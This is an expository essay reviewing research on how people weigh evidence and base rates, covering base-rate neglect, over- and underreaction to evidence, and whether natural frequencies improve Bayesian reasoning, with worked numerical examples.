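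A very diagnostic description could justify that, but the psychologist had based this one on projective tests, in which people respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots. The students expected predictions from such tests to be right only 23% of the time. An earlier 1972 version of the paper adds that Kahneman and Tversky then told the students that Tom was in fact training to teach handicapped children, and asked for an explanation. Only 24% mentioned that the description might have been wrong.

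Representativeness doesn't explain the cab problem very well, because there is no stereotype of a Green cab for the evidence to resemble. In *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) accepted that base-rate neglect also occurs where resemblance plays no obvious part.

### Turning the probability around

Another explanation is the inverse fallacy, in which people mistake the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis for the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The witness says "Green" for 80% of Green cabs, so people conclude that a cab he calls Green is 80% likely to be Green.

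The inverse fallacy and ignoring the prior both give 80% in the cab problem, so it can't distinguish them. They would give different answers if the witness still called 80% of Green cabs Green but called only 10% of Blue cabs Green. Someone who ignored the prior but used the likelihood ratio would get odds of 8:1, or 89%, while someone who committed the inverse fallacy would still say 80%. The correct answer would be 59%. The inverse fallacy also predicts that a person's probabilities for the two hypotheses will often fail to add up to 100% (here, 80% for Green and 10% for Blue), and experiments have found errors of this kind.

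The inverse fallacy can't be the whole explanation, though. Bar-Hillel told people that 80% of adults aged 25 to 35 are married and 20% are single, and that the percentage of suicides is three times as high among single people. She then asked how many of 100 suicides in this age group were single. The correct odds are 20/80 × 3, which gives about 43. The most common answer was 75, which is what a likelihood ratio of 3 gives at even prior odds. It was still 75 when the problem stated the rates as 15% and 5% of deaths, although a person who turned a probability around would have said 15. These people seem to have compared the two rates correctly and then ignored how many more people are married. The inverse fallacy also doesn't apply easily to the Dick problem, which states no probability that could be turned around.

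Asking people for likelihoods is risky when they mix up the two probabilities, because they may give a posterior instead. For example, a juror might correctly conclude that the cab is 41% likely to be Green, then answer 41% and 59% when asked how probable the witness's report is if the cab was Green and if it was Blue. The ratio of those answers is 0.7, so a report that favours Green by 4:1 appears to favour Blue. Multiplying that ratio by the prior odds counts the prior twice and gives an 11% probability that the cab was Green. This kind of confusion would explain why Edwards had to teach his subjects to keep the probability of war out of their ratios.

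### When people do use the base rate

Bar-Hillel thought people ignore base rates because they consider them irrelevant. In one study she cites, Don Lyon and Paul Slovic offered people arguments that only the base rate mattered, that only the witness mattered, or that both did. Half chose the argument for the witness alone, although the choices included the correct argument, that both mattered.

She argues that people rank information by how relevant it seems, let the more relevant item dominate, and combine items only when they seem equally relevant. Information about the particular case seems more relevant than information about a population, and so does a statistic that suggests a cause. To test this, she kept the numbers of the cab problem and changed the story.

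In one version, a pumping station has two motors. Motor A caused 85% of past breakdowns and motor B caused 15%. After a new breakdown, a device that is right four times in five identifies B as the cause. The base rate here suggests that A is in worse condition, and the median estimate of the probability that B was responsible was 40%, which is almost exactly correct. In another version, the base rate is the city's mix of cabs, but the witness heard only an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have. Like the base rate, this evidence is a statistic about cabs in general, and the median answer was 48%.

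Tversky and Kahneman got a similar but weaker effect when they made the two companies equal in size and said that one had 85% of the accidents, which suggests that its drivers are reckless. The median answer fell from 80% to 60%. They also describe an experiment by Icek Ajzen in which people judged how likely it was that a student had passed an exam. The average answer was 34 percentage points higher when 75% of the class had passed, which suggests an easy exam, than when 75% had failed. The difference was 12 points when the 75% described a group that a researcher had deliberately selected to contain mostly students who passed or mostly students who failed.

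Bar-Hillel's two stories are among her more successful ones. She ran seven problems of this type, with medians from 38% to 75%, and the most common answer across all seven was still 80%. She also didn't ask people how relevant they found each item, leaving readers to judge that by intuition. Her account is plausible, but without an independent measure of relevance, it's too easy to call whatever people used "relevant".

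Her experiments do show that people can combine two uncertain pieces of information. When one witness, right 80% of the time, said the cab was Green and another, right 70% of the time, said it was Blue, about half of the people put the chance of Green at 55%. That is halfway between the 80% and 30% that the two reports suggest separately. When both witnesses said Green, 24 of 29 people answered 75%. But two independent witnesses who agree are stronger evidence than either alone, so the answer would be 90% without the base rate and 62% with it. People were averaging the two reports, as the students with yellow and blue sticks seemed to do.

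### Ignored, or only underweighted?

A base rate matters only if the case is drawn at random from the population the base rate describes. Kahneman and Tversky only told participants that this was so, but they had made up the descriptions. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, had 97 students in Germany judge six descriptions, four of them of real people. Half the students read that the descriptions were a random sample. The other half saw ten sheets of paper marked E or L, watched the experimenter fold them and drop them into an urn, and drew one themselves.

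Among the students who only read about the sampling, changing the base rate from 30% to 70% moved the average answer by 9.8 points. Among those who drew the sheets, it moved the answer by 17.3 points. For Dick, the difference rose from 1.2 points to 17.8. Gigerenzer and colleagues put the results on a scale from 0, for ignoring the base rate, to 1, for following Bayes' theorem, and drawing the sheets raised the average from 0.35 to 0.63. That is a large improvement, but well short of 1. More than half of the students who drew the sheets still reported judging mainly by resemblance. (The drawing was a trick as well: all ten sheets in an urn carried the same description.)

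Gigerenzer and colleagues also showed that a difference of five points can be close to the correct one. Suppose a description fits 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers. A perfect Bayesian would answer 93% with 30 engineers and 99% with 70, a difference of under six points. If the description fitted 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers, the difference would be 37 points. Kahneman and Tversky's descriptions were strongly stereotyped, so their averages make the neglect look worse than it was. This doesn't explain the result for Dick, whose description was uninformative, so the difference should have been 40 points. Gigerenzer and colleagues suspected that people who had just read several vivid descriptions kept looking for clues in his. Their data suggested this, but each group that saw Dick first had only four students.

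In their second experiment, students judged whether a football team had won a match, given the half-time score and how many of its 34 games the team won that season. The students' answers were indistinguishable from Bayesian ones. Fans are used to revising their expectations of a team at half-time, whereas hardly anyone guesses the professions of randomly chosen men. However, the students relied on their own sense of how strongly a half-time lead predicts a win, so the result shows that they combined it sensibly with the base rate, not that they had the likelihood ratio right.

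Koehler (1996) reviewed this literature in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* and concluded that "we have been oversold on the base rate fallacy". He argued that people almost always use base rates to some extent, and that they use them more when they learn them from experience, when the problem is stated in frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable and more diagnostic than the other evidence.

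Part of this dispute is about the word "neglect". Tversky and Kahneman applied it to base rates that people ignore or "grossly underweight", so a small but real effect of the base rate counts as neglect for them and as use for Koehler. People don't routinely ignore base rates, as Koehler argues, but they often give them far too little weight, as Kahneman and Tversky argue. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), a commentary published with Koehler's review, found the review persuasive but perhaps overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and Bayes' theorem as a standard. Koehler's reply, *Issues for the next generation of base rate research*, reports that the commentators agreed that no simple conclusion about a general fallacy holds.

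More recent work makes it look even less likely that people neglect base rates to a single degree. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, point out that almost all the evidence comes from problems with very low base rates and very accurate tests, such as the ones in which doctors overlook how rare a disease is. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, find that answers to standard problems cluster around several different values, and that irrelevant changes in wording shift them. They attribute this to differences in what people attend to. So when the average answer suggests that people partly use the base rate, some people may be using little else while others ignore it.

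### Whose prior?

Koehler also complained that experimenters apply Bayes' theorem mechanically, without checking whether its assumptions hold or how people understand the problem. The share of Green cabs in the city is a reasonable prior only if Green and Blue cabs are equally likely to be on that street at that hour and to hit someone. Bar-Hillel herself noted that the share in that part of town would be a better prior, if anyone knew it.

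Every case belongs to many populations, and statisticians call the one that supplies the base rate the reference class. Gigerenzer, in *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning*, describes driving to an HIV test and wondering which group's infection rate to start from, since he belonged to several with different rates. *Probabilistic fallacies* (1996) argues that people who seem to misuse a base rate may often have a different reference class in mind from the experimenter's. The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), distinguishes between being permitted and being required to set one's probability equal to a base rate, and allows that a person may have no exact probability at all.

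These objections apply more strongly outside the laboratory than to the original experiments. The engineer-lawyer problem gives the makeup of the population and specifies a random draw, and people applied that base rate without difficulty when there was no description. Dick's description is unlikely to have made them think of a different population.

For real questions, the implied likelihood ratio we calculate also depends on the choice of reference class. Suppose someone believes that half the cabs near the accident were Green, and answers 80%. With that prior, the implied ratio is 4, which is correct. An observer who assumes the citywide figure of 15% would calculate 23 and conclude that this person had greatly overrated the witness.

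## How can people underreact to evidence in one study and overreact in another?

People can give too little weight to the evidence and to the prior at the same time. People in one study change their minds too little after seeing eight red chips and four blue ones, while those in another change theirs too much after hearing from the taxicab witness. Which error shows up depends largely on the prior the experimenter chose.

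### A weight for the evidence and a weight for the prior

Edwards's exponent k measured how much of the evidence people used. The economist David Grether, who in 1980 tested Kahneman and Tversky's ideas in experiments with paid participants, added a second number for the prior:

log posterior odds = a × log likelihood ratio + b × log prior odds

Both weights are 1 for someone who follows Bayes' theorem. If a is below 1, the person underrates the evidence, which economists call underinference. If b is below 1, the person neglects the base rate. A regression can find the weights that fit best, given enough answers to problems with different priors and evidence.

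Suppose, for illustration, that someone has an a of 0.8 and a b of 0.4. The taxicab witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the table shows what this person would answer in three cities with different shares of Green cabs.

| Green cabs in the city | Correct answer | This person's answer | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 41% | 60% | 8.6 |
| 50% | 80% | 75% | 3.0 |
| 85% | 96% | 86% | 1.07 |

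The person treats the witness the same way in every city, but seems to overrate him in one, underrate him slightly in another and ignore him in the third.

Most of the chip experiments used even priors. Even prior odds equal 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so b drops out of the equation and only conservatism can show. In the best-known base-rate problems, the prior strongly favors the opposite answer from the evidence. Neglecting that prior pushes the answer in the direction of the evidence, which hides any underinference. In the city with 15% Green cabs, this person would overreact to any evidence for Green with a likelihood ratio below about 180:1.

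In a 2019 survey, the economist Daniel Benjamin pooled experiments of the chip type. When people saw a whole sample at once, the weight on the evidence was 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid for accuracy. The weight on the prior was 0.60, or 0.43 with payment. When people answered after each new item, the weight on the evidence averaged 0.53 (0.25 to 1.23 across papers) and the weight on the prior averaged 0.88 (0.51 to 1.88). These averages are all below 1, the weight Bayes' rule gives to each, so on average people underweight both the evidence and the prior.

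The weight people put on the evidence varies between problems, so the 0.20 isn't a constant of human reasoning. The weight averaged 0.70 with a sample of one chip, and fell as samples got larger and chips more diagnostic. Grether's equation is useful for describing answers, but it doesn't explain why the weights change.

### Supporting evidence that lowers a belief

If b is below 1, evidence in favour of a hypothesis can make a person less confident in it. Suppose the person with weights of 0.8 and 0.4 is 90% sure of something and then gets evidence favouring it by 2:1. The correct answer is 95%, but the equation gives 81%, because discounting the prior lowers the person's confidence more than the evidence raises it. Starting from 90%, any supporting evidence weaker than about 5:1 would reduce this person's confidence.

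This assumes that people discount a prior only when something prompts them to update. In the engineer-lawyer problem, they discounted the prior once they had a description to read.

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky published data in 1992 that show the effect. People started with a 90% prior and saw ten draws, each favouring one hypothesis or the other by 3:2.

| Draws in favour, out of ten | Correct answer | Median answer |
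|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 60% |
| 6 | 95% | 70% |
| 7 | 98% | 85% |

Seven favourable draws out of ten have a likelihood ratio of about 5, but the answers imply a ratio of 0.63, which would make the draws evidence against the hypothesis. But the answers are also fairly close to the share of favourable draws, so some people may have been reporting that share, as many of Edwards's students did.

A 1977 experiment by Michael Troutman and James Shanteau is harder to explain that way. After seeing two beads, people put the probability of one of two boxes at 69.9% on average. The experimenter then drew an empty sample, with no beads in it, and asked again, and the average fell to 66.9%. When the empty sample came first, people stayed at 50%. The drop is small, but an empty sample contains no evidence, so people's estimates should not have changed.

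### Weak evidence and strong evidence

How much weight people give to evidence also depends on how strong it is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) observe that people usually know which way a piece of news points but not how far it should move them. For example, someone who knew only that a poll was favorable to a candidate would have to treat it as a favorable poll of ordinary strength. They would then update too much if the poll was barely informative and too little if it was decisive.

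Most people have some idea of the strength, but they know it is rough, so in the model they compromise between their estimate and the strength they would expect such news to have. Augenblick and colleagues measure strength by the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, ignoring its sign. If true strengths and people's errors both follow a particular bell-shaped distribution (the log-normal), the average person perceives

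perceived strength = c × (true strength)^β

The exponent β is between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when people's estimates are precise, and near 0 when the estimates are so noisy that people treat all evidence alike. The constant c depends on how strong they expect evidence to be. People overrate evidence that is weaker than a certain level and underrate evidence that is stronger.

Earlier experiments had rarely tested weak evidence. Benjamin's survey covered 21 papers with two mirror-image bags, and none of them tested single draws with a likelihood ratio below 1.5:1. To fill this gap, Augenblick and colleagues recruited 500 people online in 2021 and showed each person single cards from one of two decks. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds. The likelihood ratio of a card ranged from about 1.02 to 20, and the decks had 337 or 1,665 cards to make the arithmetic hard. The decks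 were equally likely, so base-rate neglect could not affect the answers.

Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but they treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. The estimates were 0.88 for c and 0.76 for β. People switched from overreacting to underreacting where the correct answer was 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. By this curve, people treat evidence of 1.1:1 as 1.16:1, evidence of 5:1 as 3.5:1 and evidence of 20:1 as 7.6:1.

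Treating a weak card as twice as strong as it is causes only a small error. The overreaction to a card worth 1.1:1 is little more than one percentage point, whereas the shortfall for a card worth 20:1 is about seven. The overreaction matters when weak evidence keeps arriving.

A dislike of answers barely different from 50% doesn't seem to explain the pattern. When the two decks were identical, 96% of answers were exactly 50%, so people were willing to say that a card told them nothing. In a follow-up with another 500 people, Augenblick and colleagues used priors of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The pattern was much the same with a prior of 1/3, which has no round number near it that people might favor. The switch came at 68%, or about 2.1:1, and the weight on the prior was between 0.94 and 0.98, much closer to 1 than in Benjamin's pooled data.

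The effect was stronger in people who answered less consistently, did worse on a short reasoning test, or had just started the task. The model predicts all of this, but so would most theories in which careless or inexperienced people make bigger mistakes.

### Basketball, bets and share prices

Because decks of 1,665 cards are unlike most things people judge in ordinary life, Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning after each of a series of made and missed shots. They took the correct answers from a calculator based on past games. A basket late in a close game is much stronger evidence about who will win than one in the first quarter. Fans treated first-quarter events as about 1.6 times as strong as they were and fourth-quarter events as less than two-thirds as strong, changing from overreaction to underreaction around the third quarter.

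Nobody knows the correct probability at each moment for real bets, so the test has to be indirect. It compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty is p × (1 − p). For someone who follows Bayes' theorem, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

Suppose two teams each start with a 50% chance of winning, and the half-time score justifies 60% for the leading team. A Bayesian's belief moves by 0.1, for a squared movement of 0.01. The final result then moves it from 60% to either 100% or 0%, which adds 0.24 on average. The total is 0.25, which equals the uncertainty at the start. Someone who jumps to 70% at half-time has an average total of 0.29, because the extra confidence often has to be reversed. Someone who moves only to 55% has an average total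 of 0.245.

Augenblick and colleagues applied this to more than 5 million transactions on about 260,000 sporting events from the betting exchange Betfair. In all five sports, prices moved too much early in games, when news is weak, and too little later, when it is strong. In basketball the change came around the end of the third quarter, close to where the fans in the experiment switched. Options on the S&P 500 share index, which are in effect bets on its future level, showed the same pattern between 1996 and 2018, with prices moving too much until roughly ten days before the options expired.

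These results make it unlikely that the pattern comes only from unmotivated volunteers doing calculations. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because a price is not one person's belief and time to the end of the game is only a stand-in for the strength of news. Base-rate neglect also produces too much movement, so it could explain some of the excess early in the game, but not the shortage at the end.

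### Noise and uncertainty about one's own answer

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu argued in 1994 that random error alone can look like conservatism. Suppose people's odds are right on average, but each answer is too high or too low by a factor of ten. If the correct odds are 99:1, half the people say 990:1 (99.9%) and half say 9.9:1 (90.8%). The average of the two probabilities is 95.4%, well short of 99%, although nobody is biased towards caution. The same answers can look overconfident if a researcher groups them by the probability people stated and checks how often they were right, because many of the most extreme answers are extreme by mistake.

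This is a good reason to distrust averages of probabilities, but it can't explain all of conservatism. Errors of this kind don't change the median, and the median answers in Du Charme's experiment with heights fell far short of the correct odds. Symmetrical errors also don't explain why people overreact to weak cards.

The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber proposed in 2023 that uncertainty also plays a role, because people who aren't sure how to turn evidence into a probability stay closer to the prior and underreact on average. Enke and Graeber measure this "cognitive uncertainty" by asking people how sure they are that the best answer is within one percentage point of their own.

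Augenblick and colleagues agree that people fall back on a default when unsure, but think the default depends on what they are unsure about. If people don't know which way the evidence points, the safe response is to keep their current belief. If they know the direction but not the strength, the safe response is to update by a typical amount, which is too much when the evidence is weak. Their card experiments support this, since people did overreact to cards that gave weak evidence. When they used Enke and Graeber's question, people who were more uncertain seemed to show the pattern more strongly, but the estimate was imprecise.

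### Limited attention and complexity

Evidence often has several features that affect its strength. For example, a witness may have stood close to the cab but seen it in poor light and for only a second. Augenblick and colleagues show that attending to only some of these features has the same effect as a noisy estimate. In the simplest version, where the features matter equally, β is the share of them that a person notices, so someone who notices two out of four has a β of 0.5.

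Averaging people's answers partly cancels their errors if different people notice different features. If everyone notices the same feature, they all make the same mistake, and the average is no better than one person's answer.

People's attention to hypotheses is also limited. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, give the example of an asset that is either good, with a 70% chance that its price rises, or bad, with a 30% chance. If both are equally likely at first, a rise should increase the probability that the asset is good from 50% to 70%, but people usually increase it by less. If there are also three intermediate kinds of asset, with chances of 60%, 50% and 40%, and all five kinds are equally likely, a rise should increase the probability of the best kind only from 20% to 28%. But a rise brings the best kind to mind, and people who concentrate on it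 overestimate its probability.

In experiments with bags of coloured balls, Ba and colleagues found the usual underreaction with two equally likely bags. With three bags most people overreacted, and the overreaction grew as the number of bags rose to eleven. Augenblick and colleagues' model of imprecise processing also predicts some overreaction here, because extra bags with intermediate mixtures make each ball weaker evidence. But Ba and colleagues found that imprecise processing alone explained the answers poorly with as few as three bags. Their own model, which combines imprecision with selective attention, explained them much better.

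They also found that when one of two bags was more likely from the start, people overreacted to balls that pointed to the other bag and underreacted to balls that confirmed what they expected. Base-rate neglect predicts the same pattern, as the table of taxicab answers shows.

This makes it hard to apply the chip experiments to real questions, which seldom have only two possible answers. People may underreact mainly in simple problems like the ones in which psychologists discovered the effect.

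### Judging a cause and forecasting a result

The same people can underreact or overreact to the same evidence, depending on the question they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) told people about firms that were either good or bad. A good firm's monthly share-price growth averaged 100 and a bad firm's averaged 0, with large random variation around both averages. After seeing one month's growth, people either gave the probability that the firm was good or forecast its growth in the next month.

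The two answers should be the same number. Someone who thinks the firm has a 62% chance of being good should forecast 62, because 62% of 100 plus 38% of 0 is 62. But when the question was about the firm, 61% of answers underreacted and 24% overreacted. When it was about next month's growth, 40% underreacted and 53% overreacted.

People seem to take different shortcuts in the two tasks. When judging the firm, they left the prior unchanged in 30% of answers. When forecasting, they gave exactly 100 after good news or 0 after bad news in 21% of answers, as if they were certain what kind of firm it was, and repeated the latest growth figure in another 12%. Such forecasts can be far off. For example, if growth is 100 in a month when the random variation has a standard deviation of 100, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, so with even priors the right forecast is 62 rather than 100.

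The gap hardly changed when Fan and colleagues showed people their own probabilities during the forecasting task, so the difficulty of the arithmetic doesn't explain it. The gap disappeared when they reworded the forecasting question so that the answer no longer resembled the growth figures on the screen. People seem to use whatever number looks like the kind of answer they have to give.

This also limits what we can learn from an implied likelihood ratio. An observer who infers the ratio from a change in someone's forecast may conclude that the person overrates evidence, even though the same person would have underrated it if asked directly about the hypothesis.

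### What to expect from stated ratios

With even priors, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio. So if Augenblick and colleagues are right, the ratios people state directly should also cluster too closely around a default, and be too large for weak evidence and too small for strong evidence.

The errors would compound when someone multiplies the ratios for many weak pieces of evidence. Ten independent pieces worth 1.1:1 each, all pointing the same way, are together worth 2.6:1. Based on the curve from the first card experiment, people would rate each at about 1.16:1, making the product 4.4:1. They would rate a single piece worth 20:1 at only 7.6:1. A long list of minor considerations would therefore get too much weight relative to one decisive fact.

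The default seems to change with the setting, so running a single curve backwards wouldn't correct for the compression everywhere. The curve for the first card experiment crosses from overreaction to underreaction at about 1.8:1, and the basketball curve does so at about 1.2:1. A perceived ratio of 1.5:1 would correspond to a true ratio of 1.4:1 on the card curve and 2.8:1 on the basketball curve, so it would need to be corrected down for cards and up for basketball.

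Some evidence goes against the prediction. The students who gave Eils and colleagues a likelihood ratio for each painted stick had an average slope of 1.36, while compression would have produced a slope below 1. Stating a ratio may differ enough from stating a probability that people make different errors.

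## Do natural frequencies make people better at judging evidence?

The taxicab problem is much easier with counts instead of percentages. Out of 100 cabs, 15 are Green and 85 are Blue. The witness would say "Green" for 12 of the Green cabs and 17 of the Blue ones, so 12 of the 29 cabs he calls Green, or 41%, really are Green. Counts like these, which all come from one population and keep its proportions, are called natural frequencies. They help many people reach the correct posterior, but reaching it isn't the same as judging how strong the witness's evidence is.

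### One problem, written twice

The standard example, used in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995), is about breast cancer screening. In its usual form, a 40-year-old woman at a routine screening has a 1% probability of breast cancer. The probability of a positive mammogram is 80% if she has cancer and 9.6% if she doesn't. If her mammogram is positive, what is the probability that she has cancer?

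(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

Here is a mammogram problem stated in natural frequencies. Ten of every 1,000 women have breast cancer. Of those 10, 8 have a positive mammogram, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. How many of the women with a positive mammogram have cancer?

8 ÷ (8 + 95) ≈ 7.8%

The second calculation takes one addition and one division, and uses only whole numbers. A person can ignore the base rate here and still get the right answer, because the counts already include it. The 8 is much smaller than the 95 because only 10 women have cancer and 990 don't.

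Frequencies help only if the counts keep the population's proportions. Suppose people are told that 800 of 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and 96 of 1,000 women without it. These frequencies are normalised, so people still have to factor in the base rate to get the posterior. The same goes for percentages of women. In their second experiment, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that "80% of women with breast cancer" led to no more correct solutions than "a probability of 80%" (60 and 66, out of 540 answers each).

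### How much the counts help

In their first experiment, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students in Salzburg fifteen problems, including the cab problem. They counted an answer as correct only if it was right to within rounding and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students got 16% of answers correct with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. A shorter version of each problem gave only two figures. In the cancer problem, for example, these were the share of women who test positive and the share who both have cancer and test positive. With the shorter version, students got 28% correct with probabilities and 50% with natural frequencies.

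Later studies found lower success rates. In 2017, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled results from 35 papers and estimated that people solve about 4% of basic problems when they are stated in probabilities and 24% when they are stated in natural frequencies. The results for natural frequencies ranged from 2% to 90% correct.

Diagrams explain some of the variation. When the problem includes a diagram, the success rate is 26% with probabilities and 47% with natural frequencies, according to the meta-analysis as cited in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026). Natural frequencies still add about 20 percentage points, but the success rate less than doubles, compared with the sixfold rise described above. This may be why *When, why, and for whom are natural frequency formats most effective* (McDowell and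 Jacobs, 2016), an earlier version of the analysis, listed diagrams among the things that reduce the gain. The short version of the problem also reduces it.

Alvitta Ottley and colleagues raised the success rate on a problem from about 5% to over 40% just by rewriting its text. Problems in natural frequencies usually differ in wording from problems in probabilities, so some of the apparent effect of the number format may come from the wording.

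### Why most people still fail

Many people who are given natural frequencies don't use them. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018, *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*) tested 180 students in Regensburg, most of them training to teach mathematics. Each student worked on one problem in natural frequencies and one in probabilities, and was asked to write down their calculations. When the problem gave natural frequencies, 49% turned them into probabilities before calculating. When it gave probabilities, only 18% turned them into natural frequencies, although the text mentioned a sample of 100,000 people in one problem and 10,000 in the other.

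One problem asked what share of people with fresh needle marks are addicted to heroin. The table shows how many solved it.

| Problem gave | Student calculated with | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Counts | 61% |
| Counts | Probabilities | 9% |
| Probabilities | Counts | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 13% |

The students chose their own method, but the better ones don't seem to have preferred counts. The 42 students with the most thorough mathematical education got 50% of answers right, against 21% for the rest, yet used counts no more often. Weber and colleagues attribute the choice of method to habit, since German schools mostly teach statistics with probabilities and people tend to stick with a method they know. Habit doesn't explain everything, because on their other problem, about drunk drivers, presenting counts raised success only from 19% to 22%.

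Numeracy, or skill with numbers, also affects how much natural frequencies help. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped the highly numerate ones. They concluded that even natural frequencies require a certain level of numeracy.

The numerical skill needed can't be very high, though. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment in which most fourth-grade children found the exact answer when the counts were shown as rows of icons, as did most children with dyscalculia, a learning disorder that affects arithmetic. Adults may have more trouble finding the right two counts in a paragraph of text than doing the arithmetic. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* points out that undergraduates can obviously add two whole numbers, but that they succeed far less often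 when a problem needs more than one such step.

### An evolved ability, or a clearer view of the sets?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave two reasons why natural frequencies should help. First, they simplify the arithmetic. Second, they argued, people and animals have always met events one at a time, while percentages became common only in the nineteenth century, so any mental procedure for learning from events would have evolved to use counts and might fail when given percentages. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went further, proposing that evolution produced reasoning mechanisms that take in frequencies and put out frequencies.

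Supporters of the rival account, called nested sets, think people succeed when they can see that the women who have cancer and test positive are a subset of all the women who test positive. In their view, no special ability is involved. Natural frequencies make the subset easy to see, but a diagram or a better-worded question might too. Navarrete and Mandel (2016) add in *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* that Kahneman and Tversky had already noticed the advantages of frequencies.

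Both accounts predict that people will do better with natural frequencies than with ordinary probabilities, so most of the experiments can't show which is right. In 2001, Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez ran a better test, which kept the subsets but removed the repeated events by describing one person's chances, as in "8 chances out of 1,000". People did about as well as with natural frequencies, which supports the nested-sets account. Gary Brase later found that people did somewhat better with natural frequencies than with chances, so counting real cases may help a little more.

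Another way to test the two accounts is to look at mental effort. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer explain in *Ecological rationality or nested sets* that an evolved ability should work automatically, while reasoning about sets should take analytical thought. According to Fenwick and colleagues, people with better working memory and a more reflective style of thinking do better even with natural frequencies. This seems to support the nested-sets account, but Brase replied that these abilities might just help people turn a written problem into counts, in which case both accounts predict the result.

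Two other findings are harder to explain away. If people have an evolved ability to count things, realistic pictures of people should help more than abstract symbols. Sirota and other colleagues found no such benefit in two experiments, with results favouring "no effect" by about 3:1 in one and 13:1 in the other. In another study, students learned to solve these problems using either frequencies or the wording of chance and risk. Both groups improved greatly, and the results favoured "no difference" between them by 5:1.

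These results are evidence against a separate mechanism for frequencies. They do little to weaken Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's argument about arithmetic, which depends on how the counts fit together. The two sides largely agree on that point.

### Diagrams, training and experience

Natural frequencies make little difference when people have a good enough diagram. Kunzelmann and colleagues showed advanced medical students diagrams that already contained every number they needed. The students solved 70 to 73% of problems with probabilities and 80% with natural frequencies, though they only had to find the right numbers. Starns and colleagues taught people to picture updating as comparing the lengths of bars. The learners' answers moved much closer to the correct odds and stayed closer without the bars, although the method works less well for extreme probabilities. *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian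 Reasoning Without Instruction* found that handling a pack of cards that represents the cases also helps, both with natural frequencies and with single-event probabilities.

Training also has large effects. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught some people to put probabilities into Bayes' theorem and others to draw grids or trees of counts. Almost nobody could solve the problems beforehand. Afterwards, about 60% of answers were correct with the formula and 75 to 90% with counts. Five weeks later the formula group had fallen to about 20%, while the others had forgotten little. But when the experimenters paid for correct answers, the formula group stayed at about 70%, partly because some had practised. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that learning to translate probabilities into counts raised correct answers among 160 gynaecologists from 21% to 87%.

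In all these studies, people receive numbers that someone else has already tallied. The evolutionary argument is about counts that people collect themselves, and there is some evidence that people reason better from those. Koehler's review found that people use base rates more when they learn them from experience, and in other experiments even children make sensible inferences from events they have observed.

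People can also learn from experience the frequencies they would be given in a written problem. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine a physician in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of them with a certain disease. She remembers that 8 of those 10 had a particular symptom, as did 95 of the other 990. She has therefore learned how often the symptom occurs with the disease and without it, which is what someone needs to know to judge it as evidence.

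### The posterior without the likelihood ratio

The written problems test whether people can combine numbers after the experimenter has judged the evidence for them. Suppose someone wrongly believes that only 30 of the 990 healthy women test positive. Using natural frequencies, this person will calculate 8 out of 38, or 21%, and the format won't reveal the mistake.

Natural frequencies can leave out the information needed to work out the likelihood ratio. In the short version of the screening problem, 103 of 1,000 women test positive, and 8 of those 103 have cancer. The probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is therefore 8 out of 103, however many of the 1,000 have cancer. If 10 have it, the test detects 8 of the 10 and gives false alarms for 95 of the other 990, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8.3. If 100 have it, the test detects only 8% of cancers but gives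 a false alarm for 10.6% of healthy women. The likelihood ratio is then 0.76, and a positive result is evidence against cancer. Students got half of these short problems right, but they couldn't have told from the problems how strong the evidence was or whether it was for or against cancer.

Normalised frequencies are more convenient than natural frequencies for judging the likelihood ratio. If 800 of 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and 96 of 1,000 without it do, it is easy to see that cancer makes a positive test about eight times as likely. A few of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students compared the two rates by subtracting one from the other. Subtraction is a poor measure of evidence because 90% against 80% and 11% against 1% both differ by ten points, but their likelihood ratios are 1.1 and 11.

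### Imagining a thousand worlds

A one-off event has no table of past cases, but a person can make one up. To judge whether a country massing troops on a border is about to invade, someone might imagine 1,000 worlds that resemble this one. In 50 of them the government has decided to invade, and in 45 of those it masses troops. In 190 of the other 950, it masses troops as a bluff or an exercise. An invasion is therefore coming in 45 of the 235 worlds with troops on the border, or 19%. The likelihood ratio is 45/50 divided by 190/950, which is 4.5.

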